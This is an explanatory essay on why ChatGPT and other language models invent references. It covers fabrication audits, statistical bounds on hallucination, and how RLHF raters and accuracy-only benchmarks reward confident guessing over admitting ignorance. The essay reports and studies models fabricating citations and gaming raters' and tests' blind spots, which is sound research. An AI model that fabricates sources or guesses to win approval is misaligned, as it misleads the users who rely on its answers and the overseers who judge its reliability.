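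Journals don't catch many fabrications either. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimated that 85% of the fabrications were still there. By February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers in the *Lancet* audit. In a commentary published with the audit, two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argued for retracting any paper with a fabricated reference, partly because this would make authors check more carefully. Topaz preferred to correct papers with one or two incidental fabrications, and to retract those whose conclusions depended on fabricated references. In one paper from the audit, 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated.

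Fabricated references that remain in print also make later checks harder. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them, with no sign that the works exist. A search result is therefore weaker evidence that a work exists than it was in 2023, and a careful reader has to find the work itself.

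## Why does a language model invent a reference?

ChatGPT's training as an assistant affected how often it invented references, but the tendency comes from pretraining. A base model has no catalogue of publications to consult. Where a text calls for a reference, the model generates it token by token, as it does the rest of the text.

### How likely pieces make a false whole

When the economist David Smerdon asked ChatGPT for the most cited paper in economics, it gave him *A Theory of Economic History* by Douglass North and Robert Thomas. Outsiders couldn't see the model's probabilities, so the steps here are a reconstruction. North won a Nobel prize, which makes him a plausible author for such a paper. Once "North" is in the text, "Thomas" becomes much more likely, because the two men wrote a book together. The year 1969 fits both careers. After those names, a title containing "economic history"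 is a good prediction, and many academic titles begin with "A theory of". The *Journal of Economic History* is then almost the obvious choice of journal. If the reference needs page numbers, any two numbers about 20 apart will look right.

The model picks each piece of a reference only to fit the pieces before it, and never compares the finished reference with a list of real papers. Suppose that 10 years, 50 titles, 4 journals and 100 page ranges are all plausible after the authors' names. Together they make 200,000 possible references. If the two men had written ten papers together, at most ten of those references would be real. Always picking the most likely token wouldn't solve this, because the most likely year may come from one real paper and the most likely title from a mixture of others.

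*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that many invented computer-science titles also combined real ones. For example, *Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing* doesn't exist, but *Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control for Grid Computing* and *Access Control in Cloud Computing* do. Other invented titles followed a formula, such as "A survey on" followed by the topic.

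*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer ChatGPT model, GPT-4o, did much the same in May 2025 when the researchers asked it for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Kalai wrote *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. ChatGPT got the university right but gave the year as 2002 and the title as *Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning*. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek gave a different title and said he wrote it at Harvard in 2005.

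A program that produced a whole reference at once would have the same statistical problem as a model that writes one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues point out that any set of probabilities for whole documents can be restated as probabilities for the next word, and that people also produce one word at a time. This argument ignores the limits of computation, and a real model may well start a sentence that it can't finish truthfully. After writing "Adam Kalai was born on", for example, it has to continue with some date.

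### Why some references come out right

In their study of medical references, Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave the common explanation that a program which predicts words cannot tell true from false. Walters and Wilder objected that if ChatGPT relied only on prediction, one might expect all its references to be fabricated or otherwise wrong, yet many were correct. They suspected that the software tries to recognise references and copy them exactly, and fabricates when it fails to recognise one.

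Prediction can also account for correct references, without any special procedure for copying. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's *Prospect Theory*, published in *Econometrica* in 1979, is among the best-known papers in economics, and a great many other texts cite it in almost the same words. After the authors' names, the year and the word "Prospect", a well-trained model should give "Theory" a probability close to 100%, and most of the words that follow should get similarly high probabilities.

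Small differences in these probabilities matter because a reference has many tokens. If it has 30 and the model gives each correct token a probability of 99.9%, the whole reference is right 97% of the time. At 99% per token the figure is 74%, and at 90% it is 4%. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show how the same method of prediction can copy a famous reference almost perfectly and garble an obscure one.

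This fits the reference counts, in which ChatGPT did better on books than on articles, and better on broad or heavily researched topics than on narrow ones. It also fits Walters and Wilder's finding that GPT-3.5 got the date wrong in 22% of the real works it cited and the title wrong in only 6%. A paper's subject helps to predict the words in its title but not its volume number. Part of the gap comes from the counting rule, though, because a reference with a badly wrong title would have counted as fabricated.

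However, a statement can be repeated often and still be false. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the text used in pretraining has no labels marking statements as true or false. Many people have repeated the false claim that humans use only 10% of their brains, and a model can learn it as thoroughly as a correct one. Repetition is a better guide to whether a reference is real, because people seldom used to copy references to works that didn't exist. It becomes less reliable as fabricated references enter published papers.

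Errors in the training text may also contribute, and some researchers have suggested them as the cause. Walters and Wilder were not convinced, because Google Scholar draws on untidy sources too and has not fabricated references at a comparable rate. They did think inconsistent sources might explain the wrong dates, since a paper often has different dates for its preprint, online version and printed issue.

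### Why perfect training text would not prevent errors

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that a base model can produce falsehoods even if everything it has read is true. One example in the paper is a sentence saying that someone called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well, because people write such sentences. But a program that makes up whole sentences like this will nearly always write false ones.

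An *arbitrary* fact, such as what someone ate last Tuesday, is one that nobody can work out from other facts. Sums and spelling, by contrast, follow rules, so a model can learn to get new cases right. In OpenAI's comparison, a program given enough labelled photographs can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples will teach it to work out a pet's birthday.

The same reasoning applies to people's birthdays. Suppose that the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and that 20 million of these are about people whose birthday appears only once. If we set aside one of the 100 million at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't include that person's birthday. So the next statement from the same kind of source also has about a 20% chance of being about a new person. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to the mathematician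 Alan Turing.

A good predictor has to reserve about 20% of its probability for those new people, whose birthdays it has never seen. It can't determine which date is right, so it spreads this probability over all 365. This is sensible for prediction, but when the same model writes text, 364 of every 365 of these dates are false. The model rarely writes that it doesn't know, because people who start a sentence about a birthday usually finish it with a date.

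The number of facts that appear only once in the training text matters because it indicates how many other facts the text omits. A model may still reproduce the facts that appear once accurately.

### The bound and its assumptions

In words, the theorem puts a minimum on the share of false statements a model generates. The minimum is roughly the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, less an allowance for poor calibration and two error terms. In the simplest version, Kalai and Vempala show that with a probability of at least 99%

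*h* ≥ *m* − *c* − 300 × *F*/*W* − 7/√*n*

Here *h* is the share of generated statements that are false, and *m* is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once. The term *c* measures miscalibration, meaning how far the model's probabilities for statements are from their frequencies in real text. *F* is the number of true facts of the relevant kind, *W* is the number of plausible falsehoods, and *n* is the number of training documents.

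The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, and that each contains at most one fact and no falsehoods. It also assumes that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and equally likely to appear in new text. *Innovation* (2026) drops the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to appear. The error term then grows with the amount of training text until it is so large that the theorem guarantees nothing.

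The 2023 bound is too loose for birthdays. There are 364 false dates for each true one, so the term 300 × *F*/*W* comes to 82%, and subtracting that from 20% leaves a minimum below zero. The 2025 paper has a tighter version that also allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know":

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

In this version, *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, *E* is the number of wrong answers to each question, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* is again a measure of miscalibration. The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. With 100 million examples and *s* at 20%, the minimum error rate is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% − *δ*, or about 18% for a well-calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep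 its error rate to about 20% in this case, so the minimum is close to the best achievable rate.

These figures apply when questions come up as often as they do in the training text. Chatbot users may ask about obscure people more or less often than that, so 18% isn't a forecast for any real product.

The argument depends on the model being well calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to make it so. Training penalises the model more when it gives less probability to the text that came next. If the model gave too much probability overall to the statements it rates as likely, scaling down those probabilities would reduce the penalty, so training should make that correction. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before its assistant training and less so afterwards. This is only indirect support because, as Kalai and Vempala note, calibration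 on a multiple-choice test is different from the kind in their theorem.

The theorem also doesn't make fabrication inevitable. A program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never invent a birthday, but it would be very bad at predicting ordinary text, which is what language models are trained to do in pretraining.

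### Why references don't quite fit the theorem

The theorem does not explain ChatGPT's most notorious errors very well, as Kalai and Vempala acknowledge. Most papers appear more than once in a large collection of text because authors want people to read them. Even a paper that nobody cites may be listed on its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes. If few references appear only once, the theorem's minimum rate of invented references is low, and there is "no inherent statistical necessity" to invent them.

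They suggest that the model may instead have too little capacity. Even if a model has far more internal numbers than there are papers in the world, those numbers also have to store grammar, recipes, programming languages and everything else it has learned. The model may then retain only part of a reference that appeared five times, perhaps the author's name and a few words of the title. That would produce the combinations of real pieces that researchers found.

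A more general theorem in the 2025 paper covers this case. It uses a hypothetical test in which the model separates true statements from an equal number of plausible false ones, according to how much probability it gives each. The model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its error rate on this test, again with allowances for calibration and for the number of plausible falsehoods. This holds whether the model fails the test because the facts never appeared in its training text or because it learned them badly.

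Kalai and colleagues illustrate bad learning with an old kind of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", but if the sentence starts with "He", it should end with "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model has to be wrong at least half the time, however many examples it is trained on.

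If limited capacity is the main cause, larger models should invent fewer references. GPT-4 did invent fewer than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI also changed the training, so we can't tell from this comparison whether capacity made the difference. More capacity also wouldn't help when there is no real paper to cite, as with Moskatel and Zhang's questions about unstudied migraine drugs.

### Does the model "know" that a reference is invented?

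Agrawal and colleagues tested this by questioning models separately about their own references and comparing the answers. They had each model suggest five titles for each of 200 randomly chosen computer-science topics, or 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as real if a Bing search for it in quotation marks returned any result. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand and agreed with these labels at least 99% of the time.

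The researchers then asked each model directly, ten times per title, whether the work existed. They also asked who wrote it, three times in separate sessions, and had the model estimate how much the lists of names overlapped. If a model has learned a real paper's authors, it should give the same names each time. For an invented title, it has to make up new authors in every session. In one example, the model answered "yes" twice when asked directly whether *Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey* existed, but gave three lists of authors with no name in common.

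Both methods worked fairly well for GPT-4. When one real title and one invented title were picked at random, the real one scored higher about 88% of the time on author overlap and 89% on the best direct question, compared with 50% for guessing. For the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, asking about authors worked better than asking directly. Combining the two methods gave the best results for every model, although neither was much use with the smallest, a version of Meta's Llama 2.

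Some invented references passed the test because they resembled real works. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three sessions attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The test also rejected some real papers whose titles the model could reproduce but whose authors it couldn't name.

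So a model can hold information about which references are real without using it when it writes them. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that changing how models generate text could reduce fabrication without changing their training. This is compatible with the theorems, because a base model's task is to predict text, so it would produce plausible falsehoods even if it could recognise every one of them. But the result doesn't justify the habit of asking ChatGPT whether a source was real. Users usually asked once, in the same conversation, and the direct question was the weaker method for the version they used. Searching for the title is also more efficient and more accurate, as the researchers acknowledge.

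Later researchers looked for this information inside the models. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers identified *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features is active by default when a user asks a question, and leads Claude to reply that it doesn't have enough information. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan's, activates other features that suppress this default, and Claude answers. When the researchers gave Claude an unknown name, asking which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, it declined to answer. When they switched on the features for a known answer, it replied that he plays chess.

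The same error can occur without any interference. If Claude recognises a name but has learned little else about the person, that recognition may still suppress the refusal, and Claude then makes up an answer. In one case the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and Claude named a famous paper that he didn't write. For a less well-known researcher, it said it couldn't name one. This might help explain why so many invented references are attributed to prominent experts, although nobody has shown that it does. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

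The default refusal comes from assistant training, but the recognition of familiar names seems to predate it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues found internal signals that mark whether a model recognises something, such as an athlete or a film. They located the signals with tools trained on a base model. Strengthening these signals in the chat version could make it refuse questions about people it recognised, or invent details about people it didn't. The researchers infer that assistant training reused a mechanism that pretraining had produced.

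Both studies used models newer than GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5 had similar signals, its assistant training seems to have made little use of them, since ChatGPT rarely declined to give references in the migraine study.

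## How did ChatGPT's training weigh answering against admitting ignorance?

Pretraining teaches a model to complete a reference whether or not it has learned a real one. Post-training gave OpenAI a chance to teach ChatGPT to write "I don't know" instead. In the launch post, OpenAI gave three reasons why false answers were hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. The trainers wrote example answers based on what they knew, but the best answer for the model to imitate depends on what the model has learned. OpenAI stated each reason in a single clause and gave no figures, so most of the evidence comes from InstructGPT, GPT-4 and other companies' models.

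### No source of truth

During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the model's answers, and no person judges them. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts at this stage, without any human labels. If the contractors couldn't distinguish a real reference from an invented one, the reward model couldn't learn the difference from their rankings. It also had room for fewer facts than the largest model it scored, with 6 billion parameters compared with 175 billion. The launch post doesn't give these sizes for ChatGPT.

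The contractors also had to consider helpfulness and harmlessness alongside truthfulness. When these conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The example they give of a conflict is a request for something harmful, so it isn't clear how contractors ranked an honest "I don't know" against a plausible answer.

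A made-up scoring scheme shows how much depends on whether raters notice errors. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, and so does an error that the rater misses. A noticed error costs 1 point, and an abstention earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the model's guess is right and *d* is the chance that a rater notices a wrong one, a guess earns on average

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) − (1 − *p*)*d* = 1 − 2*d*(1 − *p*)

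Suppose the model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, and an answer earns 1 unless raters notice an error, in which case it earns −1. If raters notice 20% of errors, guessing earns 0.72 on average, so training favours guessing over abstaining. If they notice 90%, guessing earns −0.26 on average, so training favours abstaining.

| Errors that raters notice | Guess is never right | Right 30% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
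|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 90% | −0.80 | −0.26 | 0.28 |

If raters notice fewer than half of the errors, even a guess that is always wrong scores higher than "I don't know". Any citation given in answer to Moskatel and Zhang's questions about unstudied migraine drugs was bound to be wrong, because there was no real paper to cite. In the Purdue experiment, programmers who knew they were looking for errors noticed 61% of the incorrect answers. At that rate, a guess scores higher on average than "I don't know" whenever its chance of being right is above 18%. OpenAI has not published how many errors its own trainers caught.

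OpenAI's trainers ranked answers instead of awarding points, but the result is much the same. If raters prefer an answer that looks right to an abstention, and an abstention to an error they have noticed, their rankings depend on how many errors they notice. When a guess has a 30% chance of being right, 86% of raters would rank it above "I don't know" if they notice 20% of errors, but only 37% would if they notice 90%. The reward model would learn to score the guess above "I don't know" in the first case and below it in the second.

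Citations would have made errors easier to notice, as an earlier OpenAI project shows. WebGPT, a language model, searched the web and cited the pages it used. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on it, told the podcast Talk RL that raters often knew nothing about an answer's topic and that judging one without the citations would have been very hard. ChatGPT had no web search at its launch, so its trainers had no sources to check unless they looked things up themselves.

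The trainers' preference for long answers probably made ChatGPT even less likely to admit ignorance, since "I don't know" is a very short answer. OpenAI wrote in the launch post that trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and gave this as one cause of ChatGPT's wordiness. Schulman had noticed the same bias in earlier work, and said that developers could counter it by instructing raters to reward brevity. Longer answers also tend to contain more claims that could be wrong. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with three claims is entirely correct 86% of the time, and one with 12 claims 54% of the time. The preference for length is one of the few facts OpenAI disclosed about ChatGPT's own trainers, but its effect on fabrication is an inference.

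### The cost of caution

A developer can make abstention more common by penalising errors more heavily. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and every wrong answer costs *k*. Guessing then pays only if

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

With *k* at 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With *k* at 9, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 90%. It would then decline questions it had an 80% chance of getting right, giving up four correct answers for every error it avoided. ChatGPT had to handle both questions about drug doses, where that may be a good trade, and pub quiz questions, where it is a bad one.

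The formula also assumes that the model can estimate its chance of being right. ChatGPT could say it didn't know something and then answer correctly after a slight rewording, so its abstentions were a poor guide to what it had learned. Schulman told Talk RL that the InstructGPT models did well on simple questions at the core of their knowledge. They had also learned that they didn't know about some things, such as current events, but they had trouble at the edge of their knowledge. He didn't think the problem was insurmountable, because a model's next-token predictions are generally well calibrated. He thought a model therefore had the information to express uncertainty about as well as a person does, though he expected practical difficulties in getting it to do so.

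Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) pointed out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model may never write "I don't know". He suggested teaching it to do so by imitation, then using a reward that is very high for correct answers, fairly low for abstentions and strongly negative for errors. He added that this is hard to get right and that a model might learn to abstain too often.

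Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT both made up facts and gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. Making the model more cautious overall would have reduced the fabrication but worsened the hedging. In December 2022, OpenAI made ChatGPT less cautious with an update that reduced how often it refused to answer.

### What the trainers knew

Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, Manke reported for UC Berkeley. In an April 2023 talk at Berkeley, summarised by The Decoder, he explained how a truthful demonstration can teach a model to make things up.

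He compared what a model has learned in pretraining to a network of linked facts. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples mostly teaches the model how to use that network. One of his examples pairs the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model learned this fact in pretraining, fine-tuning on that pair teaches it to answer questions from stored facts.

Another asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the trainer correctly writes "Solo". But if the film was missing from the pretraining text, the model has no stored information about the title, and the example still rewards it for giving one. After enough such examples, the model may learn to give specific answers in general, whether or not it has them stored.

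A trainer can also make the opposite mistake. If the trainer doesn't know an answer that the model learned in pretraining, writing "I don't know" teaches the model to withhold it. Taking more care won't solve either problem, because the trainer can check whether an answer is true but can't see what the model has stored.

The same mismatch arises when developers train one model on another's answers, as many did in 2023 to build cheap imitations of ChatGPT. Schulman predicted that a smaller model trained this way would learn to make things up more often, since it had stored fewer facts than the model it was copying. Goldberg added that it might learn to abstain whenever the larger model did, even on questions the smaller one could answer.

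Schulman's remedy was to include demonstrations in which the assistant expresses uncertainty, challenges a premise or admits an error. The model can learn these phrases by imitation, and reinforcement learning can then teach it when to use them. But he also listed reasons why OpenAI's version of RLHF taught this poorly. A ranking records which of two answers is better but not by how much, so a small flaw and a serious fabrication can count the same. Long answers usually mix right and wrong statements, and 100 lines of code may contain a single error. Raters may lack the information to verify a claim, so they end up approving "what's convincing, what sounds right".

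OpenAI had already tried collecting more detailed judgements for WebGPT. Schulman told Talk RL that raters had scored answers separately for qualities such as factual accuracy, but that using these scores hardly helped. A comparison could take half an hour and yield only one choice between two answers.

Goldberg was more confident that reinforcement learning would help. He argued that a model that makes things up will get bad scores for it in the long run. This is true only if raters notice enough of the fabrications. Under the scoring scheme above, if raters notice 20% of errors, a model will get good scores for making things up, however long it is trained.

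Some of Goldberg's readers objected instead to the argument about demonstrations. They asked why the model couldn't learn from the trainer that the film is called *Solo*, since fine-tuning usually adjusts the whole network and can add facts to it. The demonstration would then fill a gap in the model's knowledge without teaching it a bad habit.

### Testing the argument

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues examined this question using a version of Google's PaLM 2. They took short factual questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", from a dataset built on the public database Wikidata. To find out what the base model had already learned, they had it answer each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right, which was the case for about 36% of the facts.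 When asked where Benedict is, for instance, it answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct Hubbard County.

They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in those sets. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions had dropped from 43.0% to 38.8% when half the training facts were unknown, and from 37.5% to 25.8% when all of them were.

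Accuracy also fell on questions that the base model had reliably answered. On these, the version trained only on unknown facts scored 96% at the best stopping point and 56% after 50 passes.

A simple equation describes the pattern and accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

*K* is the share of the whole training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and *U* is the same share for unknown facts. A model that has learned a training set of only known facts should score about 44%, and one that has learned a set of only unknown facts should score about 29%. There was also a weaker effect on kinds of question that were missing from the training set. For example, training on the locations of obscure places could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

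So Goldberg's readers were partly right, because a model can learn new facts from demonstrations. But the model in this experiment learned them slowly and became less reliable about other facts.

This result differs somewhat from what Schulman described. He argued that demonstrations teach a model to answer when it should abstain, but in this part of the experiment the models answered every question, whatever their training set, so the only possible change was from right answers to wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues think the model had learned to give answers without relying on what it knew, and the effect's spread to other kinds of question supports this. But the model may also have lost some old facts while storing new ones. Gekhman and colleagues cite a study by Kang and others that is closer to Schulman's claim. In that study, fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating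 the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in their training data.

In their last experiment, Gekhman and colleagues took the training set in which half the facts were unknown and replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". The table shows the results at the best stopping point, as shares of all test questions.

| Training answer for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
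|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

With the new labels, the model's share of right answers fell by about 7 percentage points and its share of wrong answers fell by 35. For this model and set of questions, that meant losing about one correct answer for every five errors avoided. The labels also made long training less harmful. After 50 passes, the model was still right on 62% of the questions it answered, and it answered only slightly fewer questions.

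This is good evidence that the content of the demonstrations matters, but to apply the remedy, the researchers had to run the model more than 15 million times to find out which facts it had learned. Their method works for one-line answers, and they acknowledge that it would need adapting for longer text, such as the conversations that ChatGPT's trainers wrote. They also tested only one model.

Whether the same harm occurred in ChatGPT depends partly on how long OpenAI trained it on the demonstrations, which the company has not disclosed. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes through the data. The model was overfitting after one pass by the usual measure, how well it predicted demonstrations it hadn't trained on. They continued because further passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. Sixteen passes through their data may not have the same effect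 as 16 passes through the data Gekhman and colleagues used. But if raters tend to miss false answers, their ratings are a poor guide to when to stop fine-tuning.

### Did human feedback make the answers more truthful?

OpenAI published no fabrication, abstention or calibration rates for ChatGPT at launch. It claimed in the launch post that RLHF had brought "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs". It presented these reductions as a lesson from earlier models, and the figures behind the claim probably come from InstructGPT.

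InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarizing. It had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so this comparison can't show which of them helped. Ouyang and colleagues' paper also charts results after supervised fine-tuning alone, and one of Goldberg's readers pointed out that these models fabricated less than both GPT-3 and the RLHF models. Another replied that the chart combines models of different sizes, and that the supervised model did better than the main RLHF version only at the largest size, by a fairly small margin.

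If both readers are right, supervised fine-tuning brought most of the improvement, and RLHF may have undone some of it in the largest model. That would be a poor result for RLHF, because the contractors could check each summary against the source text in the prompt, which should have made these fabrications the easiest to notice.

Schulman's theory that supervised fine-tuning encourages fabrication concerns questions that a model has to answer from memory. When a trainer writes a summary, all the facts in it are in the prompt, so the demonstration doesn't teach the model to go beyond the information it has. The chart therefore provides little evidence about invented references, although the first reader saw it as evidence against the theory. Summarizing, extracting information and answering questions about a supplied text also made up less than 9% of the prompts that customers sent.

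Ouyang and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a test with questions that people may answer with popular misconceptions. In the introduction, they write that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the results, they call the improvements "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

The gains were clearer for GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA but improved greatly after RLHF. When asked "Can you teach an old dog new tricks?", the model rejected the proverb and answered that you can. RLHF seems well suited to correcting this kind of error, because many raters will recognise a popular misconception or can look it up quickly, while few will recognise a wrong volume number in a citation.

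Post-training made GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions significantly worse. Yet the base model and the post-trained model did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried. So post-training seems to have left the model's knowledge about the same while making its confidence a worse guide to whether it was right.

Training on preferences might do this because it rewards a model for always giving its most likely answer. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and each is right that often. In pretraining, these are the best probabilities, because any others would bring a higher penalty on average. But in preference training, always giving A earns the most reward, since A is more likely to please the rater. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 70% of the time.

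GPT-4's post-training included more than RLHF, so OpenAI's comparison can't show whether RLHF caused the miscalibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of a smaller model from Mistral. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but a third version, trained further on people's preferences, was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that miscalibration comes from learning from preferences rather than from imitating written answers. The third version's training doesn't exactly match ChatGPT's, because it used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

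No public comparison shows GPT-3.5's calibration before and after RLHF, but one measurement suggests that the model was badly overconfident. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports results on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence. Without results for the base model, this overconfidence can't be attributed to RLHF, and the difference between the two models may come from their size. The confidence of ChatGPT's wording could also be better or worse calibrated than these probabilities.

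The GPT-4 report also includes a rare comparison with ChatGPT itself, in which OpenAI tested GPT-4 and three earlier versions of ChatGPT on questions designed to provoke false answers. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model, and OpenAI said the GPT-3.5 models had been improving with each revision. But the score measures agreement with ideal answers written by people, so it doesn't distinguish invented answers from unnecessary refusals. OpenAI published neither the questions nor a result for ChatGPT's base model.

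This evidence suggests that RLHF reduced some kinds of false answers, especially popular misconceptions, and probably made the model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers were right. It is unknown whether RLHF made ChatGPT invent more or fewer references, because none of these studies counted invented references from the same model before and after RLHF.

### Tests that reward guessing

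In 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued that OpenAI and other developers had a further reason to build models that guess. Most of the tests developers use to compare models count only the share of questions answered correctly. A wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, which is the same as setting *k* to 0 in the formula above, so a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. A model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday will be right about once in 365 attempts, while a model that answers "I don't know" will never score. Kalai and colleagues argue that such tests encourage fabrication indirectly, because developers want high scores and so choose training methods that produce models that guess.

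OpenAI's report on GPT-4 includes scores from exams that reward leaving a question blank over answering it wrongly. The AMC mathematics competitions give 6 points for a correct answer, 1.5 for a blank and none for a wrong answer, so a contestant who leaves all 25 questions blank gets 37.5 points. On the AMC 10, GPT-4 scored 30 and GPT-3.5 scored 36, both lower than a blank paper would have scored.

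Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, to show what measuring accuracy alone can miss. The models were o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small model from the GPT-5 series.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Even a small penalty for errors reverses the ranking. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, the two models tie when 24 − 75*k* = 22 − 26*k*, or when *k* is about 0.04. So o4-mini is better only for someone who would accept about 25 more wrong answers to get one more right.

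The newer model abstained on about half of the questions, yet its share of right answers was only 2 percentage points lower than the older model's, a much better tradeoff than in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. Still, it was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, so users had reason to doubt those answers too. OpenAI chose this example, and the two models differ in more than their willingness to guess. The figures show that a model can abstain often with little loss of accuracy, but not which change in training made the difference.

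Kalai and colleagues recommend changing the main tests so that a confident error scores lower than an abstention. They think adding a few special tests for honesty would achieve little while hundreds of others reward guessing. They also reject the idea that only very capable models can abstain well. A model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

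This argument is about language models in general. OpenAI has not said how far accuracy tests guided its choices for ChatGPT in 2022, so applying the argument to the launch version is an inference. The raters' preferences are a more direct explanation, because they were used in the training itself. Under both explanations, a model that guesses will do better than one that admits ignorance if errors go unpenalized, either because a rater misses them or because a test doesn't deduct points for them.

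More recent evidence on references is somewhat encouraging. The models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested in 2026 omitted details of references far more often than they invented them. An omission is a kind of abstention, and readers can see it at once. But every request was about a real paper, so the tests didn't cover cases where the correct answer was that there was nothing to cite.

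## What did the updates of December 2022 and January 2023 change?

OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT three times in its first two months and described each update in its *ChatGPT release notes*. After the first, on 15 December 2022, the company wrote that ChatGPT was "now less likely to refuse to answer questions". It said the second, on 9 January 2023, made the model "generally better across a wide range of topics", with "improved factuality". The third, on 30 January, was said to bring "improved factuality and mathematical capabilities".

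The first two notes also announced ordinary features. In December, OpenAI began adding a history of past conversations and tested a daily message cap, which users could raise by giving feedback. In January, it added a button to stop a reply before it finished. The note of 30 January was a single sentence, and Sean Endicott joked about its brevity in Windows Central's *ChatGPT just got an update that makes its responses more accurate* (2023).

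### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI did not explain how it had changed the model, and the notes contain no test results or error rates. "Improved factuality" could mean that the share of false answers had fallen from 20% to 19%, or from 20% to 2%. Anyone deciding whether to rely on ChatGPT could not tell from the notes how accurate it was. Sanjeev Kumar of the chatbot company Boost.ai told Tech Monitor (2023) that even 99% accuracy would not be enough for dealing with a business's customers, because any slip could make the business liable.

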